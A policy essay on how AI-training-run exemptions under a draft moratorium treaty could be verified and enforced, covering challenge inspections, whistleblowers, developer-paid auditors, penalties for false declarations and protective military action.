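Inspecting declared facilities doesn't help if the illegal run is somewhere else, so Article X allows challenge inspections of suspected sites. Any party can request one. If the Executive Council agrees, the host state must open the site within 24 hours. During the wait, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. The requesting state and the suspected state must both approve the inspectors, and no state has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

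The 24-hour deadline works well for hardware but badly for files. A cluster of 2,048 H100s fills 256 servers with the usual eight chips each, and nobody could easily get those past a guarded gate in a day. But the operator could send 100 gigabytes of weights over the internet and wipe the drives before the inspectors arrived.

The voting rule is a more serious flaw. The council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The two governments would still have their intelligence services, but challenge inspections would be weakest against the two states most able to hide a large run. A better rule would exclude the suspected state from the vote. Failing that, the agreement could treat a refusal as a violation in itself, as Baker and colleagues suggest for states that don't cooperate with verification.

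Inspectors also need to know where the hardware is. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. It is therefore uncertain whether the services would find a secret copy of the medical cluster. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret sites, partly because several small sites can train one model together.

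### Employees who know about a violation

Employees are one of the few sources that can reveal an undeclared site, since people have to build, supply and run it. An engineer may also notice that the declaration doesn't match her work, even if nobody has told her about a violation.

Article X protects employees, contractors, suppliers and their families from retaliation. It cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting, and has states offer them asylum. But legal protection is of little use to someone whose phone and computer the government monitors. Baker and colleagues propose that the developer regularly send relevant employees to a nearby office that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that a whistleblower wouldn't stand out. Employees could read the parts of the declaration that concern their own work and say privately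 whether they are true.

Inspectors can also interview people during the same visits, since those who have agreed on a false story may contradict one another about dates or machines. The questions would have to stay within agreed limits, or the interviews would become a way of collecting trade secrets. Article IX of the draft, on restricted research, lets a researcher's home state oversee interviews. That protects the researcher from misconduct, but few people would accuse their government in front of one of its officials.

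A violation is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. If each has a 3% chance of reporting it (an invented figure) and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 78% with 50 people but only 14% with five. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 529 to Llama 3. A medical company would have a smaller team, and a government could choose loyal people and keep them under watch. The number of people who know will also fall if AI systems take over more of the engineering.

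Rewards for whistleblowers might help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, paid them about $600 million in 2023. Rewards also attract false accusations, so the international body should pay only after it has independently confirmed a report.

### Espionage and cost

States may refuse inspections because they expect inspectors to spy, and some inspectors probably would. Escorts and limits on what leaves the building reduce the risk, but they help less while Article X requires every finding to be shared with Washington and Beijing. Monitoring devices could also contain hidden equipment for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, published designs and take randomly chosen devices apart to check them. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep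 distrust. But an AI inspector might leave with a method worth several months of progress, whereas a missile inspector couldn't carry away a working missile.

Cost is a weaker objection. At the 2025 prices Scher and colleagues give, 128 H100s would cost about $4 million, compared with about $64 million for the medical cluster, and inspectors could reuse them for other runs. The United States already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Developing and securing the equipment would cost more, and governments would have to pay for that work before the first exempted run.

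### Whether verification will become harder

Governments may also lose some of their present ability to verify. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that smuggling and ordinary sales could spread AI chips too widely to track, and that better methods of distributed training could let small clusters do the work of a large one. Each would make undeclared runs easier to hide. Barnett also expects verification to be harder if a dangerous model already exists, because nobody knows how to prove that every copy of its weights is gone. Inspectors would then have to monitor clusters small enough to run the model, as well as those large enough to train it.

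Better algorithms may be the biggest problem, because they could let a developer match the medical model on undeclared hardware, which re-running and inspecting declared runs would not detect. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lower rate, matching the medical model in three years would take about 1.1e23 FLOP. Sixteen H100s, which need no declaration under MIRI's draft, would perform that much computation in less than seven months.

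That calculation assumes that progress continues at its old pace, which a moratorium with research restrictions is supposed to prevent. Some of the changes Barnett describes are also reversible, such as a state's refusal to admit inspectors. He acknowledges that nobody can say when the loss would become permanent, and concludes that governments should act early. That argument could justify acting at almost any time, so it doesn't settle when a moratorium should begin. It is more persuasive as a reason to track chips and develop monitoring equipment now, since both take years and would also be useful under weaker rules.

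If monitoring could no longer be trusted, Barnett proposes, as a last resort, switching the chips off and letting rival states confirm that they are off. Inspectors can check this far more easily than they can check what a running chip is being used to train. A moratorium could continue with the chips off, but it could no longer allow exempted runs.

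## Independent auditors of declarations

Inspectors from an international body could check the medical developer's declarations. A private auditor could also do this, much as accountants check a company's books. Illinois and California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. Neither law was written for a moratorium, and under both the developer pays its own auditor.

### Auditors, evaluators and inspectors

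An auditor checks a statement against the evidence and certifies whether the statement meets a set standard. For the medical run, the statement might be that training used 3e24 FLOP, counted by the method in the exemption. An evaluator tests the model itself, for instance on hacking tasks. An inspector acts for a public authority and may have legal powers that a private firm lacks, such as the power to enter a building. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months and may notice things that someone on a scheduled visit would miss.

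The same firm can do several of these jobs, so a certificate has to specify which ones it did. Checking the FLOP total and testing whether the medical model can design a virus are separate jobs, and a certificate for one doesn't cover the other.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants offer two main levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor collects enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, and gives an opinion that the statement is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does much less work, mainly asking questions and looking for inconsistent figures. It then concludes only that it found nothing to suggest a material error. An error is material if it is large enough to change a reader's decision.

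The table suggests what each level could involve for the medical developer.

| Declaration | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP total | Repeat the model and hardware calculations and ask about any gap | Also test the chip counters, job logs and power readings behind them |
| Data inventory | Compare the list with supply contracts and storage records | Also open random files and trace them to their suppliers |
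| Custody statement | Review the list of copies and the rules on access | Also hash the copies on site and test whether the access controls worked throughout the period |

Limited assurance is too weak for the FLOP total. A developer that declared 25% utilisation but achieved 40% would pass, because its two calculations would still agree.

Reasonable assurance depends on how large an error counts as material. Financial auditors often start from about 5% of profit. For the medical run, 5% of the compute is 1.5e23 FLOP, which is more than MIRI's draft allows for an entire post-training run. A much tighter margin isn't realistic yet, because the utilisation estimates by Pedersen and colleagues were within two percentage points of the true value in controlled tests, and at 40% utilisation a two-point error is also 5%. The exemption should therefore set the margin, and the certificate should state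 it.

An auditor has to check the data inventory by sampling files, as inspectors would. Even if 299 random files all match their labels, almost 1% of the data, or about 100 billion tokens, could plausibly be mislabelled.

For a custody statement, an auditor can give reasonable assurance about the listed copies of the weights. The auditor can't certify that there are no other copies, only that the controls against copying worked. Financial auditors have a similar problem with hidden debts, but they can ask a company's banks, while an auditor of weights has no equivalent third party to ask about stolen copies.

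A newer proposal, made for frontier AI, is a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) meant to standardise what different audits can conclude. It runs from AAL-1, an audit over a limited period, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. An exempted run would need a level closer to the top of the scale, because the developer has more to gain from deception.

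### Audit laws and promises in 2026

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July. The law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that, unlike California and New York, the state requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines these developers as companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models above 1e26 FLOP. The medical run uses about a thirtieth of that compute. The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

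The Illinois auditor checks whether the company has "substantially complied" with its duties to follow a safety framework, publish reports about its models and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor doesn't have to certify a FLOP total, a data inventory or a list of weight copies. A yearly audit could also happen many months after a 43-day run ended.

The auditor may see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the company can require the auditor to read these on site and forbid copying or note-taking. The full report goes to the company, which has 30 days to publish a redacted version and send it to the state's emergency-management agency and attorney general. Both offices can ask to see the report, but the Illinois General Assembly allows redactions in that case too. A regulator could therefore learn that the auditor found a deviation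 without learning what it was.

California must open a register of auditors by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which reproduces the statute. From then on, only registered auditors may check the internal controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must list anything they couldn't examine and keep their evidence for at least 10 years.

AB 1405 bars auditors from checking their own work or having interests that would impair their independence, though they can accept reasonable pay for the audit. It also bars a company's former employees from auditing work they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the bill would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law forbids this only during the audit, so an auditor could join the company as soon as the audit ends.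 Licensed accountants follow their profession's own independence rules instead.

A companion law, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), has the same state agency designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must take the main steps by January 2028. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary and says the organizations must be independent of the companies they assess.

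The White House accord of 29 September is even vaguer. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed a one-page document that calls for robust internal controls and outside auditors but gives no details and sets no consequences for a company that ignores it. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of company leaders.

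Anthropic also hosts embedded evaluators voluntarily. They could be more useful than a yearly audit, since they might see a change to the training data in the week it happened. But a company that invites evaluators can limit what they see or ask them to leave. An exemption would have to guarantee their access and let them contact the international body without the company's permission.

| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays | Access | Who sees the findings |
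|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Everything reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | The developer in full; the state and the public with redactions |
| California AB 1405 | The developer, from the state register after 2029 begins | No general right of access; the auditor must report gaps | The developer |
| California SB 813 | The developer decides whether to take part; the state designates the verifiers | By agreement, since the scheme is voluntary | Verifiers report yearly to the agency and the Legislature |
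| White House accord | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Embedded evaluators | The company chooses; no common rule on pay | Whatever the company allows | No general duty to tell a public authority |

There may be too few auditors to check the declarations. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that the Illinois law describes a profession that doesn't exist. Accountants know how to collect evidence but not how to train a model, and most people who know how to train a model work for the companies that need auditing.

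Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes mandatory outside testing of large models, either by a government agency or by private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks. These testers would be evaluators more than auditors, but a public authority would oversee the private firms, and a moratorium should require the same oversight of private auditors.

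### Why a paid auditor may be lenient

The argument that developer-paid auditors will be too lenient has four premises. The developer chooses the auditor and can replace it. The auditor wants to be hired again. The developer wants a clean report, because a bad one could end its exemption. The auditor has enough discretion to write an undeserved clean report with little risk of being caught. If all four are true, an auditor can expect to lose money by being strict, even if nobody offers it a bribe.

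SB 315 deals with only part of this. It bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the audit's result. But in practice, next year's contract can still depend on the result, because the developer doesn't have to explain why it changed firms. In such a small market, an auditor would depend heavily on each client. If an audit firm's only possible clients were the six companies that signed the White House accord, losing one would shrink its market by a sixth.

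The third premise is the easiest to dispute. A certificate is worth buying only if people believe it, so a developer that wants to reassure hospitals may prefer a strict auditor. This argument is stronger for voluntary audits than for mandatory ones, where a developer may just want to pass. An auditor's reputation also suffers only if its mistakes are discovered. A bankruptcy can reveal that a company's accounts were false, but a hidden copy of the medical model might never be found.

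### The Gujarat trial

Environmental regulators have studied this problem in an experiment. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain polluting factories had to hire and pay private auditors, who measured the factories' emissions and reported to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year trial there in which 473 factories were randomly divided into two groups, one of which kept the existing system.

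For the other group, the researchers made several changes at once. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had independent technicians repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, while the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. Some audit firms worked in both groups and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the difference wasn't just due to one group having better auditors. Factories under the new rules also reduced their pollution.

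This is strong evidence that auditors respond to who hires, pays and checks them. It is weaker evidence for any single remedy, because the factories got most of the changes at the same time. Checking an auditor's work is also harder for AI. A technician can measure a chimney again, but a second auditor of a finished training run depends on the developer's records.

### Which remedies would work for an exempted run

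If the regulator assigns the auditor, the developer can't replace that auditor. But random assignment needs a reasonable number of competent firms, and it achieves little in a state with only two. The developer's own government may also want a lenient result, so the international body should make the assignment.

Pooled fees weaken the financial tie between auditors and developers. Developers would pay into a fund, which would pay auditors at a fixed rate. A charge of 10 cents per chip-hour (an invented figure) would raise about $210,000 from the medical run. The auditors' rate has to cover a thorough audit, or audit firms will save money by checking less. Pooling also does little if the developer still chooses its auditor.

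Rotating auditors after a set period would hardly matter for a 43-day run. It is more useful for custody of the weights, which may last for years. A new auditor may question an arrangement that its predecessor had stopped noticing, but it also has to learn an unfamiliar system. If the developer picks the replacement, every candidate still has a reason to seem easy to work with.

Liability would make the auditor pay for a negligent certificate. If a lenient report is worth $1 million in future fees and has a 5% chance of being discovered, the auditor would have to owe at least $20 million on discovery to make leniency unprofitable (these figures are also invented). Few small firms could pay that without insurance, and no firm could cover the damage from a pandemic. An early version of SB 813 would instead have given developers of certified models a presumption of reasonable care in injury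 lawsuits, and so a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The Legislature's summary of the final law in CalMatters no longer includes this presumption.

Re-auditing a sample addresses the fourth premise, that leniency is unlikely to be discovered. If the body repeats one audit in five and a repeat exposes a lenient report 80% of the time, each lenient report has a 16% chance of exposure. A firm that wrote five would have a 58% chance of being exposed at least once. There would probably be few exempted runs at first, so the body could repeat part of every audit instead of sampling them. The developer would have to keep the counter records, checkpoints and data that the second auditor needs.

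The best combination is auditors assigned by the international body, pooled fees and re-audits, which is also the closest to what worked in Gujarat. Making auditors liable for gross negligence would also help. Rotating auditors adds little once the developer no longer chooses them.

### Whether a rival state would accept the certificate

A private auditor's certificate is most useful to the developer's own government, which has to vouch for the declaration. That government can license the auditor, question its staff and prosecute it for lying. China could do none of this to an American audit firm. Chinese officials would also worry that the American government was helping the developer to cheat, and even an honest firm can't rule that out if it depends on that government for its licence.

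Secrecy makes this worse because SB 315 lets a company redact the published audit report to protect American national security, and the redacted passages may be the ones the Chinese government wants to read.

Amodei models his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. States often accept each other's aircraft certificates, but only while they trust the regulator that issued them. In March 2019, after two crashes, China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX two days before the FAA did. China's regulator could do this because it controls access to Chinese airspace, but it can't shut down an AI model in an American data centre.

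A joint audit would be more convincing. One firm from each state would examine the same records, and both would have to sign the certificate. The firms would still need a method that both governments accepted. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes work together on the technical capacity for them. Those institutes could also agree on which auditors are competent.

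Even without a joint audit, a rival state's inspectors could build on a private auditor's work. The auditor would already have matched the medical run's job logs to its chip-hours and traced samples of its data to hospitals, and the inspectors could choose some of those items to retest. They would need the auditor's working papers as well as its certificate, so the exemption should give them access to both at the training facility.

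## Penalties for false or incomplete declarations

When inspectors or auditors find that a declaration was wrong, the punishment should depend on how much the developer was to blame, and what the developer has to undo should depend on the effect of the error. Suppose a software bug makes the medical developer train for two days longer than its exemption allows. Nobody deserves prison for that, but the developer still has a model it had no permission to train, so it should have to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

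### A scale of fault

Misreporting ranges from mistakes by careful people to hidden training runs. Scher and colleagues list remedies for violations of their draft agreement but don't match them to degrees of fault, so the scale in this table is only a suggestion.

| Misreporting | Example | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A bug miscounts tokens despite proper testing | None, if the developer corrects the figure at once |
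| Late report | An accurate weekly report arrives three days late | A fixed charge for each day |
| Negligence | Engineers never test the formula behind their utilisation figure | A fine, and an outside check at the developer's expense |
| Omission | The data inventory leaves out a dataset | A fine that depends on the reason |
| Deliberate falsehood | The developer measures 40% utilisation and declares 25% | A large fine, loss of the exemption and prosecution of the people responsible |
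| Concealment of a forbidden run | The developer trains a model it never declared | All of these, plus loss of the model and the chips |

A late report or an omission can be innocent or deliberate, so its place in the table is only a starting point for setting the penalty. Some delays also do much more harm than others. A final report that arrives three days late barely inconveniences the inspectors, but if a developer waits three days to report an intruder on its checkpoint server, the intruder has time to copy the weights many times.

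Intent is hard to prove. The developer has the records and the staff who made them, so it should have to show that it took proper care. An accuser who alleges a deliberate lie should have to prove it, for instance with a second set of accounts or an engineer's testimony.

### Four versions of the medical run

Suppose the medical run uses 3.3e24 FLOP, 10% over its budget, and the developer reports this. If the developer asked for permission before passing the permitted margin and the international body agreed, it did nothing wrong. If it reported the overrun only in its final report, it was late and probably negligent, because its software counts tokens during training. It might have to pay a modest fine and use the checkpoint from the last permitted day.

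Now suppose the developer trains the same model but declares 3e24 FLOP in its final report. The model is no more dangerous than in the honest version, but the body had no chance to refuse the extra training. The undeclared 3e23 FLOP is three times MIRI's limit for post-training. A developer that knew the true total has lied and should lose its exemption, even though a 10% overrun is fairly small.

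An undeclared data source may not change a run's compute. A developer could replace 500 billion tokens of web text with virus genomes from a data broker, and its FLOP total and hardware records would still be correct. The omission is an honest error if the broker mislabelled the files and the developer had checked a reasonable sample, but a deliberate falsehood if the developer left the genomes out of its inventory because the body would have refused them. In both cases the run should stop for biology tests, because the model has learned from the genomes.

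A second, undeclared run is the worst of the four. A developer that understated its utilisation so it could train a second model with 1.8e24 FLOP has broken the ban itself and lied to hide it. The main run should lose its exemption too, because the developer obtained that exemption with a false utilisation figure.

### What existing laws punish

Because there is no moratorium, no law penalizes false declarations under one, but several existing laws penalize false statements an AI developer might make.

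The European Commission's *Article 101* sets out the EU's fines for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a company that "intentionally or negligently" breaks the relevant rules, ignores a request for information, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. An honest error by a careful company therefore carries no fine. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must tell the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

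The EU sets a lower maximum fine for false answers to national authorities and to notified bodies, which assess some products before sale. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII* gives the maximum for a company as €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. A hospital product built on the medical model might come under this rule, so the same false answer could carry a different maximum fine depending on who asked.

The American state laws have much lower maximum penalties. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids developers of models trained with more than 1e26 FLOP from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was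 reasonable in the circumstances.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. A smaller company that trained a model of that size and lied about its risks would break the law without facing this penalty. Legislators cut the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to an analysis from the California Legislature.

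New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same ban and the same exception. From 1 January 2027, a large developer will risk a penalty of up to $1 million for its first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026). Only the attorney general can sue under the act. Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026) still carries an earlier text, which allowed up to $10 million for a first violation.

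Of these rules, only the general American offence of making false statements to federal authorities carries a prison sentence, normally of up to five years. The U.S. Code's *Statements or entries generally* covers anyone who "knowingly and willfully" makes a materially false statement in a matter within federal jurisdiction, or conceals a material fact by a trick or scheme. Negligence wouldn't be enough. The offence has no compute threshold, so if an American medical developer had to file its declaration with a federal agency, a deliberate lie about 3e24 FLOP could be a crime. A statement made only to an international body might not be covered, which is a good reason to make developers file with their own government first.

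No authority appears to have used any of these provisions yet to punish a false account of a training run. New York's rules aren't in force, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The closest real case is the lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his allegation that the company "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the legal grounds as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither article mentions the false-statement rule in SB 53.

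Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices he objects to. OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found, and points to the technical and independent reports it has published since July.

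The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) relays a report that, in the complaint, the state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas incompletely, with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations.

The dispute is only a rough guide to how a moratorium would work, because it concerns what OpenAI told the public and investigators rather than a formal declaration about a run. But it does show how slow courts are. Four months passed between the attack and the lawsuit, almost three times the length of the medical run, so an exemption can't rely on a court to stop a run in time.

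### When a fine deters

A company that cares only about money will be deterred from lying if:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the lie

"Detection" here has to mean that a violation is both found and punished, since a developer pays nothing for a violation that inspectors find but can't prove. For a company with $50 billion in yearly turnover, the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $1.5 billion. If the company expects a 50% chance of paying it, the fine deters only lies that would gain the company less than $750 million. The table compares this with the American state laws, for a single violation.

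| Law | Maximum fine | Largest gain deterred at 50% detection | At 10% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | $750 million | $150 million |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | $1.5 million | $300,000 |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $500,000 | $100,000 |

The state fines are too small to deter even a company the size of the medical developer. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour per H100, leaving 2,048 H100s idle for a ten-day evaluation costs about $1 million. A developer that hid a bad test score to avoid one such halt would save twice the expected fine under SB 53, assuming a 50% chance of detection. Prosecutors might treat each false weekly report as a separate violation, which would raise the total to $6 million over the run, but deterrence shouldn't depend on whether a court accepts that count.

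Even a fine set at a large percentage of turnover can also be too small if detection is unlikely. At a 5% chance of detection, deterring a violation that gains the company $750 million would take a fine of $15 billion, or 30% of its turnover. Delay weakens fines further. If the company pays five years later and discounts future costs at 10% a year, a $1.5 billion fine is equivalent to paying about $930 million today. At a 50% chance of detection, that fine deters only violations that gain the company less than about $470 million.

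Making a company give up its gains, as Bonta wants OpenAI to do, doesn't deter by itself. A cheat that loses its gains half the time still comes out ahead on average. Combined with a fine, though, surrendering the gains helps a good deal:

largest gain deterred = fine × chance of detection ÷ (1 − chance of detection)

At a 50% detection rate, the $1.5 billion fine would then deter gains of up to $1.5 billion instead of $750 million. At 10%, the limit would rise only from $150 million to about $167 million. Better inspections are therefore more useful than better-designed fines when most violations go undetected.

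Using fines to deter false declarations assumes that the company can pay and that its managers care about its losses. A $1 billion fine would deter a medical company with $20 million in assets no more than a $100 million fine, because either would bankrupt it. An executive might also collect a bonus for a successful model and leave before the company is fined.

### What money can't do

Halting training is the most useful response to a false or incomplete declaration about an exempted run, because a developer that pays a fine still has the model. The body should be able to order a halt while it investigates. A fair rule would require a specific reason for suspicion, such as a failed re-run, and let the developer appeal quickly.

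If the run has finished, the developer may have to delete or surrender the weights, which takes away what it gained by lying. The penalty should also cover any models derived from the original. But inspectors would be relying on the custody declaration of a company that has already lied to them, so they should assume there may be another copy. Deletion can also hurt hospitals that use the model in good faith. If the model has passed its safety tests, the body could keep it running under someone else's control until the hospitals find a replacement.

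Losing access to chips punishes a developer and helps prevent another violation. Without its $64 million cluster, the medical developer can't easily repeat the violation. If the developer rents its chips from a cloud company that didn't know about the lie, the body should cut off the developer's access and leave the chips with their owner.

Personal liability matters because executives can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. A named senior officer should sign each declaration and certify that they made reasonable enquiries. Without the enquiry requirement, an executive could avoid liability by making sure nobody told them the true FLOP count. The officer should have real authority over the run, because otherwise the company could choose a junior employee to take the blame.

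Article IX of MIRI's draft requires each state to impose proportionate penalties on people and organisations that conduct restricted research. Scher and colleagues think these penalties may need to be severe and cite the fines and prison terms in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Article IX doesn't mention false declarations about training runs. Any state that wants to grant exemptions should make such declarations punishable by law before the first exempted run starts.

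### Leniency for developers that correct themselves

Suppose the medical developer discovers in week four that its data inventory is wrong. If it will pay the same fine whether it confesses or gets caught, it has a good reason to keep quiet, because it might not get caught. It will report the mistake only if:

penalty after reporting < chance of detection × penalty after silence

If the fine for hiding a mistake is $10 million and the chance of detection is 50%, the penalty for a self-reported mistake has to be below $5 million for reporting to have a lower expected cost than silence. If the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty has to be below $1 million. Self-reported mistakes therefore need the lowest penalties where inspections are weakest, which is uncomfortable because developers are also most tempted to lie there.

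One objection to leniency is that it encourages carelessness. If corrections are free, a developer can save money by filing a sloppy declaration and fixing whatever it notices later. Suppose, with invented figures, that careful checking costs $300,000 and lowers the chance of a serious error from 20% to 5%. Even if the developer always finds and reports its errors, it will pay for the checking only if each reported error costs it more than $2 million. If half of unreported errors are detected, the penalty for not reporting one must then exceed $4 million, or the developer will hide its errors. SB 53's maximum penalty would be too low.

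So correcting a declaration should reduce the penalty but not remove it. The body could forgive most of the fine if the developer reports an error within, say, three days of discovering it and before learning that inspectors are looking. The developer would still pay for any new checks and give up any benefit from the error, such as extra training. The reduction would shrink with each further correction of the same kind. Honest errors made despite proper care would still carry no fine. These conditions would exclude corrections like Syria's, which repeatedly came only after inspectors had found problems.

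Existing law does little to encourage corrections. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act let developers amend incident reports when they learn more. The RAISE Act also requires developers to file a disclosure statement, with a civil penalty of $1,000 for each day that a company fails to correct false information in it. A daily penalty is a good idea because a company that corrects sooner pays less. But the statement covers owners, addresses and contacts, not training, and 43 days without a correction would cost only $43,000.

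### When the developer's government has to answer

A government that passes on a false declaration has misled other states, even if the developer deceived it first. South Korea, for example, said its nuclear institute had deceived it. Under Article XI of MIRI's draft, a state that doubts the medical declaration notifies the developer's government and the Executive Council. The government has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain.

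The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to 10 days for a similar reply, and Scher and colleagues say that even their five-day deadline may need shortening. The medical cluster does 3.5e23 FLOP in five days, and Article XI doesn't require it to stop while the reply is pending. An exemption could require it to stop when the doubts are serious.

If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the council can have the technical body collect documents and hold closed technical sessions. The doubting state can also request a challenge inspection. If the council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, make the violating state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend the "protective actions" defined in Article XII, which include military force.

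The choice of penalty for a state should take into account how far the state itself was at fault. If the developer deceived the government, and the government then prosecutes the developer and opens the facility to inspectors, little more than extra monitoring is needed. A government that ignored obvious warnings should temporarily lose the right to vouch for exempted runs. If a government helped to hide a second run, taking away hardware or imposing sanctions would be justified.

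The main flaw is that under MIRI's proposal the council acts by unanimous consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself, just as it could veto a challenge inspection. A smaller country might lose its chips over a violation for which either of those two would face no formal penalty. Other states could still impose sanctions on their own, but those often fail. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions didn't stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

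### Protective actions and uncertain evidence

Under Article XII, a state may act on "credible evidence" that someone is violating the agreement by working towards superintelligence, or is about to. It can sabotage computers, seize chip clusters or destroy them by military force. Such measures must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the state must first try other means, such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop, and it may not use the action to take territory or change a government. States can also act against a country that has withdrawn from the agreement.

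Scher and colleagues argue that states already act this way, citing the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They argue that written rules make the threat clearer and allow the agreement to limit abuse. They also hope the deadlines in Article XI are short enough for states to wait for a ruling before they act. These points are reasonable, since leaving force out of the treaty wouldn't stop a frightened government from using it.

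The objection is that the evidence will often be ambiguous. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a forbidden run is hidden at one of 200 declared clusters, and that a monitoring method catches 95% of such runs but also flags 5% of compliant clusters. It would flag about ten compliant clusters, so the chance that any one alarm is real would be only about 9%. If a second method with the same error rates also flagged that cluster, the chance would rise to about 64%, and with a third it would be about 97%. This works only if the methods' errors are independent, so three readings from the same faulty power meter would be no better than one.

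A 9% chance justifies questions and an inspection, but it falls far short of justifying an air strike on a data centre that might be training a model to read X-rays. The draft doesn't define "credible evidence". The If Anyone Builds It version presumes that unauthorised runs are meant to create superintelligence. A medical company's secret second run could therefore meet one of the conditions for military action, although an attack would almost certainly be disproportionate.

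The draft's safeguards against mistakes are weak because a state doesn't need the council's approval before it attacks. The council reviews the attack afterward, when the destruction and any deaths can't be undone. If the United States or China launched the attack, it could block a finding that it had acted wrongly. Article XII prohibits other parties from retaliating against a measured protective action, but a nuclear-armed state whose territory has been bombed may not accept that the action was measured.

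Waiting for certainty is dangerous too, because a hidden run might finish and its weights might spread. The best response to weak evidence is therefore one that states can reverse, such as switching the chips off under Article VII, which doesn't require proof that the owner lied. At $2 a chip-hour, switching off the medical cluster for two weeks by mistake would cost about $1.4 million, and the international body could compensate the developer.
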